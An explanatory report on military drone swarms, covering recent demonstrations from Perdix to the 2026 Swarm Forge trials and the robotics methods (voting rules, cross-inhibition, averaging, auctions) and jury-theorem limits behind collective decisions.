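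Real systems can combine these methods, and how much a person can see depends on the combination. Some experts have argued that swarms are unpredictable by nature, so appropriate human involvement is a contradiction in terms. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reply that loss of control is possible but not inevitable. They seem to be right, at least for small groups. Eight drones working from one list are easy to understand. The objection is much stronger for a large swarm with emergent coordination, where people can judge the result only as it appears. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accept that as numbers grow, people have to direct the swarm as a whole because they cannot control each robot.

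### The first large demonstrations

The table lists what people decided and what the robots apparently decided in the best-described cases. Most of the information comes from developers or armed forces, who usually describe the robots' decisions vaguely.

| Case | Robots | Fixed by people | Settled by the robots or their software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | The task | Formation, and how to regroup after losses |
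| OFFSET, 2021 | Over 300, in two test systems | The goals | Part of how to reach them |
| Gaza, 2021 | Unclear | The search for rocket crews | Unclear |
| Pasika | Unclear | The area and the targets | Routes, and circling until called |
| Swarmer, 2025 | 3 | The target, found with the scout | Which bomber attacks first, and when |
| Auterion in Florida, January 2026 | 4 | The targets | Formation, spacing and final approach |
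| Auterion in Maryland, 2026 | 5 | The tank and five spots on it | Formation and final approach |
| Salisbury Plain, June 2026 | Up to 6 | The zones to scan | How to carry out the scan |
| Lockheed Martin, 2026 | Unclear | When to intercept | The shape and place of a barrier |

In October 2016, three American F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, reports that the group had no lead drone and adapted as drones joined or left. According to GovConWire, the Perdix drones demonstrated "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and self-healing". Self-healing means that the remaining drones rearrange themselves after a loss, but nothing repairs the lost drone. The drones seem mostly to have decided where to fly relative to one another.

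OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, involved much larger numbers of robots in urban settings. According to Centrum.cz, DARPA reported in December 2021 that the final experiment had used two test systems with a combined total of more than 300 aircraft and small ground vehicles. The experiment was research into how people and robots work together, and the machines did not necessarily form a single swarm.

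Enabling people to control the swarm was probably the harder part. In 2019 an expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that people were still far from being able to interact intuitively with close to 250 robots, which was OFFSET's goal. At the final experiment, operators were trying tablets, phones, and virtual- and augmented-reality displays, which suggests that DARPA had not yet settled on a good interface.

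Little evidence about Chinese swarms is public. UNIDIR lists a Chinese swarm of 56 boats among projects for patrolling and protecting a perimeter, but does not describe how the boats divided the work. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also quote Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, who wrote in 2017 that the People's Liberation Army saw swarm techniques as a way to overwhelm the defences of high-value targets, perhaps including US aircraft carriers. Kania's analysis is evidence of interest, but it doesn't establish what Chinese swarms can do.

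Israel is usually credited with the first use of a swarm in combat, in Gaza in 2021. The Straits Times reports that Israeli forces used it to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets, but that it is unclear how the drones communicated. That detail matters most because, if the drones sent their video to operators who then redirected each one, the operators did the coordinating. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) rightly says only that Israel "reportedly" used a swarm.

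### Small swarms in Ukraine

The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering makes Pasika, whose name means "apiary". Drones that use it fly by themselves to an area people have chosen and circle there, communicating with one another by radio, until an operator orders them to strike targets the operator has identified. The drones decide how to get there and wait without getting in each other's way, but they don't choose what to attack. A National Guard drone operator told The Straits Times that Pasika had helped stop massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individually flown drones.

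Swarmer, another company active in Ukraine, lets its drones decide slightly more. It reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with one scout, two bombers and a single operator. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers then attack it automatically. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that such drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. With two bombers, this is about as small as a collective decision can be, but it is collective because neither the operator nor a prior plan sets the order.

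The same article calls swarms a "battlefield staple", which is probably an exaggeration. The Straits Times wrote in March 2026 that Ukrainian suppliers were deploying them "on a small scale". Swarmer says it has tested up to 25 drones together, but this is not evidence that soldiers use that many.

### Auterion's demonstrations

In September 2025, Auterion introduced Nemyx, software meant to make drones from different manufacturers act as a single unit (Auterion, 2025). On January 8, 2026, US troops at Camp Blanding in Florida launched four first-person-view drones towards a column of inflatable tanks. One drone guided the other three to their targets, which exploded at almost the same time. An official told DefenseScoop that it was the first "kinetic" swarm on American soil, meaning the first to strike with live explosives. The official did not specify whether or how the drones had used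 AI.

This was the leader-follower method, with one operator choosing the targets. Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese account of Auterion's live-fire test in Florida, reports that the software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach. Auterion's Lorenz Meier told The Straits Times that if the group loses one drone, another takes over its target. That capability is more interesting than striking simultaneously, which drones can also do by each attacking at a preset time.

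A demonstration on a Maryland farm, reported in August 2026, involved five quadcopters and a working British tank from the Cold War (InternetUA's *Bloomberg*, 2026, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report). The drones took off and formed a V. The operator viewed the tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five separate spots on it, lifted a red cover and pressed a button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each locked on to its own spot, and hit the side of the tank one after another with chalk instead of explosives.

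The operator in Maryland had chosen the tank and the five points of impact. According to RTVI, a Russian-language outlet, the operator had also assigned each drone its spot. The drones flew in formation, but after the button press they behaved much like five homing munitions. Anyone who watched only the last few seconds would have greatly overestimated how much the drones had decided as a group.

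Meier says that drones with Auterion's technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, several hundred of them with software that helps to identify the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces was unable to comment on that claim. InternetUA reported in August that these drones act autonomously but singly, so the strikes are evidence about autonomy, not swarming. The Straits Times had suggested in March that Nemyx might already be in use in Ukraine, but the InternetUA report is later and more specific.

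### The Swarm Forge trials

The Florida strike was part of the launch of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme to test swarms with soldiers every three months. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wanted the programme because the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to deploy robots in coordinated masses, according to its March 16 call for proposals, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026). Companies had to fly at least four drones at once, and the drones had to work in a "non-deterministic" way, meaning the same order need not produce the same sequence of actions each time.

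DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that officials wanted "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm and "meaningful human command" over the systems. These aims are consistent in UNIDIR's terms, because people would keep the command layer and leave most of the control and coordination to software. But officials also asked for "in-field learning", which could change how confident the software must be and which types of object it recognises during a mission. If the software made those changes itself, it would be changing what counts as a target, which is a decision for the command layer.

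The Pentagon chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for the June trials at Camp Blanding, according to Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic scenario. Some proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area of operations. A defence official told Bloomberg that these drones had probably relied on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

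Human commanders rejected the proposals. The mistake was mainly a recognition error that a single drone could have made, so it isn't evidence of poor coordination. It is more worrying that the pickups were outside the area people had set. A geographical limit is among the simplest instructions to give a swarm, and it should have ruled out the pickups even if the software classified them as military vehicles. According to InternetUA, the official also said that the Pentagon had found no company that could do everything it needed and would combine the work of several.

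The Pentagon planned a third round for September 2026, in which companies would try to launch several drones from one launcher. Its results do not appear to be public. An exercise with a similar name ran at Camp Blanding from September 26 to October 2, but ExecutiveGov's *Florida National Guard Tests UAS, C2 at Drone Crucible 26.3* describes units sharing positions and video with headquarters, not a swarm. Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, reports that in a live-fire demonstration there in November, the US Army combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missiles to evaluate options for future formations.

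### Searching and blocking

Swarms don't have to attack anything on the ground, and the British trials resemble the rescue on the moor. The Army experimented with eight drones for eight weeks, and reconnaissance was one of the main uses it had in mind. Dstl had two industry teams build competing versions. According to a caption in the defence publication Janes about a test flight of eight aircraft in April 2026, AI would control the swarm in a real operation, but people would decide on any use of lethal force.

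The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a wider experiment that year with Australian and American troops. In June, the three countries tested swarms on Salisbury Plain in southern England. Up to six drones took off together to scan assigned areas while software coordinated the mission and sent back the images, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*, a Romanian news report. If the software divides the search badly, the drones may cover some ground twice and miss the rest, but the error does not directly cause anyone to be shot.

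Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated a swarm that defends against other drones. Radar detects an approaching group, software triggers a truck-mounted launcher to release the defending drones, and these form a three-dimensional barrier in the attackers' path. The barrier changes shape as the attackers split up or turn. An operator decides when the defenders may lock on to individual attackers and intercept them. The company says the barrier still worked when two drones temporarily lost their connection.

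The company credits this to "self-organizing drones", but it describes a swarm-management module that calculates the best formation and assigns the tasks. That sounds more like centralized control, with the drones themselves avoiding collisions on the way. This is probably good for a supervisor, because a person can look at the central module's plan.

### How far the technology has come since 2020

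In 2020 UNIDIR judged that military swarms were "not yet operational" and that the technology was "rather brittle". None of the projects it surveyed had reached operational use, and most had run only in laboratories or other controlled settings.

The first judgement is out of date for small groups. Ukrainian soldiers have used Pasika and Swarmer's software in combat, and American troops have tested swarms with live explosives. The judgement still seems about right for large swarms. The biggest demonstrations, Perdix and OFFSET, were experiments, and no report of swarming in Ukraine offers good evidence that dozens of armed drones divided up targets among themselves. Auterion told Biggs, a technology journalist, that it had shown "swarms of 22 systems" with the US Marine Corps. Bloomberg later described two groups of 11 flying at the same time. These may be the same 22 drones, and two groups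 of 11 would be easier to coordinate than a single swarm of 22.

Swarms are still brittle, and adding drones can make them more so. The Straits Times notes that if a V2U loses sight of the drone ahead of it in the queue, it may jump ahead and take its followers with it. Participants in Swarm Forge had trouble setting up their radios and fitting enough computing power on small drones. Larger groups depend on mesh networks, in which drones share data directly with one another, and these are hard to scale up. Some Ukrainian analysts suggested in March 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, mainly because of this difficulty.

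## How a group of robots reaches one decision

Swarmer's two bombers reportedly decide between themselves which attacks first, which could take a single exchange of messages. Fifty drones would have a much harder time agreeing on one landing site when none has inspected every site and most are too far apart to communicate directly. Roboticists have published several methods for this, tested mainly in simulations and on small, slow laboratory robots.

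Valentini (2019), in *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole*, defines a collective decision as a choice that nobody can trace to any individual member of the group. In one kind, consensus, all the robots settle on the same option, such as one landing site. In the other, task allocation, they divide a set of jobs among themselves.

### The best-of-n problem and the honeybees

The best-of-*n* problem is the task of getting a group to agree on the best of *n* options when each member has only partial, noisy information. If drones have to land in either a meadow or a car park, *n* is 2. Each robot stores an "opinion", a label for the option it currently favours. Each option has a quality, such as how flat the ground is, and a cost, such as how far away it is. The group has decided once a large majority hold the same opinion. Valentini wants that majority to be as large as possible,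 because a divided group may lose members when it moves.

Some versions of the problem have no single right answer. If the meadow is flatter but the car park is closer, the best choice depends on how much extra flatness justifies another kilometre of flight, and the robots' designers have to decide that before the robots can start.

Many of the solutions come from honeybees. In spring a colony splits, and half or more of the bees leave with the queen to find a new nest. A scout that finds a good site returns and performs a "waggle dance", which tells other bees where the site is. As March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023) explain in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, scouts dance longer for better sites. Those sites attract more visitors, who come back and dance for them too. When enough bees support one site, the whole swarm moves there. The swarm can find the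 best site even though most of the bees visit only one or two.

Valentini's framework for robots has three matching parts. A robot explores an option to estimate its quality, advertises that option to nearby robots, and then applies a decision rule to keep or change its opinion. The robots repeat this cycle until the group agrees. Most of the methods below differ mainly in the decision rule.

### Copying a neighbour

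The simplest rule is the voter model, in which each member of a group repeatedly adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. Physicists and mathematicians used it long before roboticists did. The group eventually agrees, but not necessarily on a good option. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2014), in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*, added a behaviour seen in bees, which advertise better options for longer, and called the result the weighted voter model.

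Suppose a large group of rescue drones has to choose whether to search a riverbank or a quarry first. The riverbank looks more promising, so it has a quality of 1 and the quarry 0.8. A drone that favours the riverbank flies over it, estimates its quality, returns to a shared meeting area and broadcasts "riverbank" for, say, ten minutes. A drone that favours the quarry does the same for its site but broadcasts for only eight. When its time is up, each drone randomly picks one of the broadcasts it can hear, adopts that opinion and goes to inspect that place. The pick doesn't take into account the other drone's estimate of quality, so quality affects the choice only through the length of the broadcasts.

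The effect is easy to calculate if all the drones update in rounds and mix well enough that each hears a fair sample of the group. If a share *p* of them favours the riverbank, the broadcasts for the riverbank and the quarry are in the ratio *p* to 0.8 × (1 − *p*). The odds that a drone copies "riverbank" are therefore 1.25 × *p*/(1 − *p*), so the odds in favour of the better option multiply by 1.25 every round. From an even start, the riverbank has 55.6 percent of the drones after one round, 75 percent after five and 90 percent after ten. The group reaches 95 percent agreement, or odds of 19 to 1, in the 14th round, since the odds after 13 rounds are about 18.2 to 1.

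The group takes much longer to choose between similar options. If the quarry's quality were 0.95, the odds would grow by only about 5 percent a round, and the group would need 58 rounds. In a search, choosing the second-best area does little harm when the two are almost equally good, but the drones use up their batteries while they decide.

Valentini and colleagues showed that an infinitely large group following this rule always agrees on the better option, provided that some robots favour it at the start. A real group can still agree on the worse one. If one drone in 100 favours the riverbank, the formula predicts 95 percent agreement on it after 34 rounds. But in a group of 100, only a single drone favours the riverbank at the start. If that drone copies a neighbour that favours the quarry before another drone copies it, no drone will inspect the riverbank again.

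In their simulations, too, larger groups chose correctly more often. With ten robots and site qualities of 1 and 0.875, the chance of choosing the better site was not much higher than the share of robots that had favoured it at the start. Random sensor errors in the quality estimates barely changed how often the group was right, even when the errors were much larger than the difference between the sites. However, these errors were independent and averaged zero, so they tended to cancel out, which would not happen with errors that all the robots shared.

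### Following the majority

A robot can also listen to several opinions and adopt the most common one. In the simplest version, each robot draws three opinions at random and adopts whichever appears at least twice. If a share *p* of the group favours the riverbank, all three opinions are for the riverbank with probability *p*³, and exactly two are with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding these gives the share in the next round, 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

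This formula has no term for quality, because every drone advertises for the same length of time. A share of 0.55 rises to 0.575, and a share of 0.45 falls to 0.425. The table shows the percentage of drones that favour the better option under both rules from those two starting points, using qualities of 1 and 0.8 for the copying rule.

| Round | Weighted copying, from 55% | Weighted copying, from 45% | Majority of three, from 55% | Majority of three, from 45% |
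|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 51 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 70 | 62 | 66 | 34 |
| 5 | 79 | 71 | 83 | 17 |
| 7 | 85 | 80 | 98 | 2 |
| 14 | 97 | 95 | Over 99.9 | Under 0.1 |

The majority rule reaches a decision in seven rounds, while copying takes about twice as long. Copying one opinion preserves the group's existing division on average, so only the longer advertising can shift it. A majority vote is faster because it widens any lead, but it widens a wrong lead as readily as a right one. If the first few drones get a misleading view of the quarry and 55 percent of the group start out favouring it, the group will settle on the quarry within seven rounds, whereas it would have recovered under the copying rule.

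Weighting the advertising by quality makes the majority rule more likely to choose the better option. In the same simplified model with qualities of 1 and 0.8, the tipping point drops from 50 percent to about 34 percent, so the better option can win even if it starts with much less support than the other. It still loses if it starts below the tipping point, whereas weighted copying in a very large group has no tipping point.

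The number of opinions each robot consults also affects the speed and accuracy of the decision. If an opinion's share is 0.55, one round of majority voting raises it to 0.62 when each robot consults nine opinions, compared with 0.575 when it consults three. Consulting more neighbours speeds up the decision but raises the tipping point, which makes errors more likely. Designers can balance the two by limiting how many opinions a robot may collect. Even-numbered groups do slightly worse than odd-numbered ones because they can tie, and a robot that keeps its old opinion after a tie helps whichever side is already ahead.

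### One hundred Kilobots

Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016) tested the majority rule with weighted advertising on real robots in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*. A Kilobot is 3.3 centimetres wide and costs about €120. It moves on vibrating legs at up to a centimetre per second and exchanges infrared messages with nearby robots. The researchers put 100 Kilobots in the middle of an arena a little under two metres long, with a site of quality 1 at one end and a site of quality 0.5 at the other. Half the robots started out favouring each site.

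Each robot travelled to the site it favoured, returned to the middle, advertised that site and then took a majority vote among the opinions it had just heard. In ten runs a robot could count at most five opinions, including its own, and in another ten it could count up to 25. Each run lasted 90 minutes.

*Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm* (Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, 2015) reports that the swarm passed 90 percent agreement after about 60 minutes when each robot could count up to 25 opinions, and after about 70 minutes when the limit was five. The difference was modest partly because the robots rarely had 25 neighbours within range. On average, they counted 8.6 opinions under the larger limit and 4.4 under the smaller one.

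In every run, a large majority of the robots came to favour the better site. The swarm almost never agreed unanimously, because some robots had flat batteries, stuck motors or such poor steering that they couldn't reach the other site and change their opinion. The swarm could still choose the better site despite these failures, which is one of the main attractions of having no leader.

The experiment is good evidence that the method works on crude hardware, but weaker evidence about the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The runs show the gain in speed but not the loss of accuracy, because the robots never chose the wrong site. This isn't surprising, since one site was twice as good as the other and the robots started evenly divided, far above the tipping point. The evidence for the loss comes from mathematical models, which predicted the course of the experiments well once the researchers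 had slowed the models down by a factor of three.

The comparison with copying also comes from models. In the 2016 model, under the conditions of the experiment, the majority rule decides 1.89 times as fast as weighted copying, with about the same accuracy. A simpler model in the 2015 paper gave a ratio of 1.61. When the worse site's quality was 0.99, the majority rule was up to 20 times as fast. Robots whose batteries last a few hours can run out of power before the slower rule produces a decision.

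The Kilobots took an hour to choose between two ends of a table, which Valentini and colleagues attribute mainly to the robots' slow speed rather than to the rule they followed. Each robot made only about seven trips in 90 minutes. Faster robots could presumably make the same number of trips in much less time.

### Breaking a tie

When two options are equally good, copying can leave a large group divided almost indefinitely. If the meadow and the car park both have a quality of 1, the odds multiply by 1 each round, so they don't change. Honeybees have a "stop signal" that helps break such ties, and the robot version is called cross-inhibition. When a robot that favours the meadow hears "car park", it becomes uncommitted and stops advertising, rather than switching to the car park. Only uncommitted robots adopt the opinions they hear.

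Suppose 45 percent of the drones favour the meadow, 35 percent favour the car park and 20 percent are uncommitted. Each drone meets one other at random, and learns nothing if the other is uncommitted. The meadow loses about 16 percent of the group (0.45 × 0.35), because those drones hear "car park" and become uncommitted. The car park loses the same number in the same way. But the meadow gains 9 percent of the group (0.20 × 0.45) from the uncommitted drones, while the car park gains only 7 percent. The meadow's lead grows from 10 points to 12, then to 16 in the next round. A small chance lead therefore becomes a decision, even though neither site is better.

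*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compares copying and cross-inhibition when some of the information robots act on does not reflect what their peers think. For example, a robot might occasionally form its opinion from the ground beneath it, or meet a robot that never changes its mind. The researchers used mathematical models, simulations and 24 runs in which 50 Kilobots on a floor of red and blue tiles had to agree on a colour. A colour's quality was either its share of the floor or a separate number that the researchers assigned. Using a separate number let them make the worse colour the easier one to find.

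When the worse option was 92 percent as good as the better one, the copying rule produced a stable majority only if no more than about 5 percent of updates came from outside the normal exchange of opinions. Cross-inhibition still produced a clear majority at 17 percent, and at 40 percent in a variant where robots treated the outside information more cautiously. Cross-inhibition was also faster, and its speed hardly changed with swarm size, whereas copying became slower in larger swarms. Runs with real robots largely matched the predictions.

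However, the clear majority sometimes favored the worse option. Without any bias, copying was usually the more accurate rule. Like the majority rule, cross-inhibition can turn an early lead for the wrong option into a firm decision. Larger swarms made this error less often. So did swarms with a moderate amount of outside information, because it could keep agreement on the worse option from lasting.

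The better rule depends on how harmful a deadlock would be. A bee colony that splits between two nest sites may not survive, so quickly choosing the second-best site is a good result. The same is true of drones that must land before their batteries run out. But if the drones have to decide whether a bridge is safe for people to cross, a deadlock is much better than a confident mistake, because it shows the operators that the evidence is unclear.

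### Who hears whom

The calculations above assume that every robot hears a fair sample of the group, but real robots hear only their neighbours. March-Pons and colleagues studied how much this matters by having up to 35 Kilobots imitate bees in a circular arena. Each robot started uncommitted and could commit to a site by discovering it or by imitating others. The probability of committing to a site is (1 − *λ*)*π* + *λf*, where *π* is the chance of discovering it independently, *f* is the share of robots already advertising it, and *λ* is how strongly the robots rely on one another. If *π* is 0.2, *f* is 0.4 and *λ* is 0.75, the probability is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. The robots decide independently when *λ* is 0, but as it approaches 1 they nearly always imitate others and rarely check sites for themselves.

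In the original model of bees, every bee can see every dance, but the Kilobots used only messages from robots within 7 centimetres. They could still reach a consensus, but its strength depended on how crowded the arena was and how the robots moved, as well as on the balance between discovery and imitation. Crowding and movement let messages pass from robot to robot across the whole arena. If the robots are too spread out or don't move, the group splits into smaller groups that don't exchange messages.

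Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) found in *When less is more* that more communication can make a swarm worse at changing its decision. They tested several behaviours based on the voter model in an environment where the best option could change. In models, simulations and experiments with 50 Kilobots, swarms adapted better when each robot had fewer communication links. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* gives the example of drones that watch a forest fire and have to direct help elsewhere when the fire changes direction.

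The reason is that only a few robots notice a change at first. Suppose two drones out of 50 have seen the fire turn. If every drone can hear all the others, a drone that copies a random opinion has about a 4 percent chance of copying one of those two, and the two are very likely to copy the outdated view. If drones hear only their four nearest neighbours, most of them hear nothing new at first. But a drone close to the fire might have both informed drones among its four neighbours, and so a 50 percent chance of copying one of them. A small cluster can then keep the new opinion and spread it outwards.

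An older experiment suggests that large groups, despite their accuracy, are slower to change. In *Self-Organized Discrimination of Resources*, ten robots gathered at the only available site, then moved to a better one that the researchers added five minutes later. In simulations with more robots, however, the time they took to move grew exponentially with group size. These robots used a different rule, so the result may not apply to all swarms.

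Talamali and colleagues' result concerns a short communication range that is the same everywhere, so it doesn't show that a swarm benefits from broken links or from gaps in coverage that the robots don't know about. Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2022), in *Collective Decision Making in Communication-Constrained Environments*, studied places where some areas weaken or block messages. When the robots mapped those areas together, they reached agreement at least three times faster with no loss of accuracy.

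### Letting some of the robots decide

All these methods occupy the whole swarm, which is wasteful if the question is easy. In *SubCDM*, Fuady, Tarapore and Soorati (2025) let a subset of the robots decide, leaving the rest free for other work. They simulated 100 robots that had to work out whether black or white tiles were more common on an eight-metre-square floor. The share of black tiles ranged from 34 percent, which is easy to tell from half, to 48 percent, which is hard. They repeated each case 100 times.

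In one version, a leader first recruits only the robots in direct contact with it. If these don't reach a stable agreement within a time limit, the leader adds robots two links away, then three, and so on. In the other version, each robot joins at random, with a probability that rises if it keeps detecting disagreement. Both versions therefore automatically involve more robots in harder questions.

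Both versions were about as accurate as the full swarm, but slower. The version with a leader was more fragile. When robots failed intermittently and the leader was lost, another robot had to take over and reassess the situation. Poor communication also made the subset smaller and its decisions worse. In the leaderless version, a failure rate of 10 percent cut the number of deciding robots by only 11 percent. However, a supervisor can query a leader to find out whether the group has decided, whereas each robot in the leaderless version has only its own estimate.

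### Averages and auctions

When robots need to agree on a number, they can use averaging consensus, in which each robot starts with its own measurement and repeatedly moves it towards its neighbours' values. Suppose three survey drones have measured snow depths of 12, 15 and 24 centimetres in different parts of a field, and need the average before they choose where to land. The first and third are out of range of each other, but both can communicate with the second. In every round, each drone subtracts its own number from each neighbour's and adds a third of each difference to its own number.

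The first drone raises its number from 12 to 13. The second lowers its number by 1 because of the first drone and raises it by 3 because of the third, which takes it to 17. The third drops its number from 24 to 21. After another round the numbers are 14.3, 17 and 19.7, and they keep getting closer to 17, the true average of the three measurements. This works because whatever one drone adds, its neighbour subtracts, so the total never changes. No drone needs to know how many others there are or collect all the data.

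Averaging is unsuitable for choosing between separate options, because the midpoint between two good landing sites may be in a lake. Valentini treats problems with a continuous range of answers, where averaging can work, as a separate branch that control engineers have studied intensively, and notes that solutions from other branches of engineering often require more communication than simple swarm robots can manage.

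Robots can divide up work by holding an auction. Each drone calculates a score for each task, much like the score in the moorland search, and uses it as a bid. Suppose the three drones have to survey a meadow, a wood and a ridge, one area each.

| Drone | Meadow | Wood | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Second | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The first and second drones both bid for the meadow, and the third bids for the ridge. The drones pass on the highest bid they have received for each area, so the second drone receives the bid of 10 for the meadow. It gives up the meadow and takes the wood, where its score is 3. The total is 10 + 3 + 5 = 18. This plan is workable but not the best, because the total would have been 9 + 9 + 5 = 23 if the first drone had taken the wood and left the meadow to the second. The first drone chose the meadow because it compared only its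 own scores.

The consensus-based bundle algorithm extends this to drones that can take several tasks each. A drone builds a list of tasks, adding whichever would increase its total score the most, and exchanges its bids with its neighbours. If another drone outbids it for a task, it drops that task and everything it added afterwards, because it scored the later tasks as if it would also be doing the earlier one. It then bids again. Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How, who published the algorithm in 2009, proved that the bidding ends with no two drones holding the same task, provided that messages can get from any drone to any other and that taking on one task never makes another more valuable. Under those conditions, the total score is also at least half of the best possible.

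The algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least half of the best possible total score, and in the example it reaches 78 percent. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the scores are accurate. If the drones score the meadow too highly, the algorithm will send a drone to survey it instead of a place that matters more.

### From the arena to the battlefield

In the 100-robot study, beacons under the floor broadcast each site's name and quality to the Kilobots, because the robots' sensors were too simple to measure anything more realistic. This was a sensible way to study agreement by itself, but on a battlefield most of the difficulty lies in getting that information. A better voting rule would not have stopped the drones in Florida from proposing civilian pickups if most of them had made the same recognition error.

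The laboratory robots also had other robots nearby and could return to a site repeatedly, so a wrong opinion meant only another trip. A drone over a battlefield may get one look at a vehicle before it drives away. *Sparse Robot Swarms* (2020) adds that robots in existing swarms are typically only 1 to 10 body lengths apart. For drones 30 centimetres wide, that would mean flying 30 centimetres to three metres apart, which is useless for searching a large area. Drones that spread out have fewer neighbours to poll and are less likely to hear from a fair sample of the group, even before anyone jams their radios or sends them false messages.

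These are partly engineering problems, and faster robots with better sensors and radios will reduce them. But engineering may not be able to supply the quality scores. A rescue team can decide in advance that flatter, closer landing sites are better, and can test whether the scores match its judgement. A comparable score for an attack would have to put a number on proportionality, which is a judgement the law requires commanders to make. Voting rules and auctions can help a swarm find the option with the highest score, but someone still has to decide what the score should measure.

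## How a swarm can agree on the wrong answer

Voting improves a swarm's judgement only if its members make different mistakes. If fifty drones all mistake a tractor for a tank, they will agree quickly, and a supervisor who receives their fifty matching reports will learn little more than from one.

### The jury theorem

The best argument that many robots judge better than one comes from a theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that members err independently, so one member's mistake gives no clue about the others. The chance of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty, as the Stanford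 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains.

Suppose nine survey drones each photograph a bridge and independently judge whether a flood has damaged it, and each is right 80 percent of the time. The majority is right when at least five drones are, which happens 98 percent of the time.

If all nine drones have the same view of the bridge and give the same answer half the time, the majority is right 80 percent of the time in those cases and 98 percent in the rest, or 89 percent overall. If they always have the same view and give the same answer, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as a single drone.

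| Number of drones | Always independent | Share one answer half the time | Always share one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| 9 | 98% | 89% | 80% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90% | 80% |

Nine drones that share an answer half the time are about as accurate as three independent ones, and adding a thousand more to the nine would raise their accuracy by only one percentage point.

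Independence is also hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their votes still depend on common causes, such as shared evidence or the noise and heat in a room. Two drones that never exchange a message can both misjudge the bridge because of the same fog.

Drones in the same fog often make their own random errors, but the theorem still doesn't apply when the fog is bad enough that most of them will be wrong. Suppose that four bridges in five are easy to judge, and each drone is right about those 95 percent of the time. The fifth has a misleading shadow, and each drone is right about it only 20 percent of the time. Each drone is then right 80 percent of the time overall. A majority vote of nine drones is almost always right about the easy bridges but wrong about the misleading ones 98 percent of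 the time. Overall, it is right 80.4 percent of the time, less than half a percentage point better than a single drone.

The supervisor could insist on a unanimous vote. In this example, unanimous answers would be right more often, about 95 percent of the time. However, the drones would fail to agree on 47 percent of the bridges, and someone would have to send the drones back or look at the pictures. Unanimity also gives no protection when the drones always give the same answer.

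### Copies of the same model

Robots in a swarm often carry the same camera and the same trained recognition software, which puts them close to the last column of the table. Two copies of a model will normally give the same answer to the same picture. Drones that look from different angles receive different pictures, which helps with chance errors, such as a branch hiding part of a vehicle, but helps much less with errors that come from the training. A second copy of the software that proposed attacking civilian pickups in Florida could easily have proposed the same thing after viewing them from the other side.

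*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that similar models may produce similar errors on the same input. The best measurements come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 of them on one set of tests and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent on the second, about double the baseline rate or more. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models. Better recognition software may therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch by voting.

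Voting can even make a group less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The best model answered 90.5 percent correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. These were different models answering exam questions, so the figures don't transfer directly to drones. But if different models share this many errors, copies of one model are unlikely to be much more independent.

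Mixing sensors can make a swarm less likely to agree on a wrong answer, but only if each kind of sensor is accurate enough. Suppose three of the nine survey drones carry ordinary cameras, three carry heat cameras and three carry radar, and each trio shares its errors but is independent of the others. If all three kinds of sensor are right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 90 percent of the time. If the heat cameras and radar are right only 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 83 percent of the time. At 65 percent, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time, and the supervisor would do better to trust the ordinary cameras alone. Mixed sensors also cost more to buy and maintain, and somebody has to test each kind.

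### Errors that spread

Robots that start out independent can lose their independence by listening to one another. As with the majority rule, an early lead for the wrong option can grow into a firm decision. Copying also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If one drone misreads the bridge and 30 others adopt its opinion without looking, the supervisor sees 31 votes that rest on a single photograph. Valentini warns that outdated opinions can also distort a robot's decision, so it should count only those it heard most recently.

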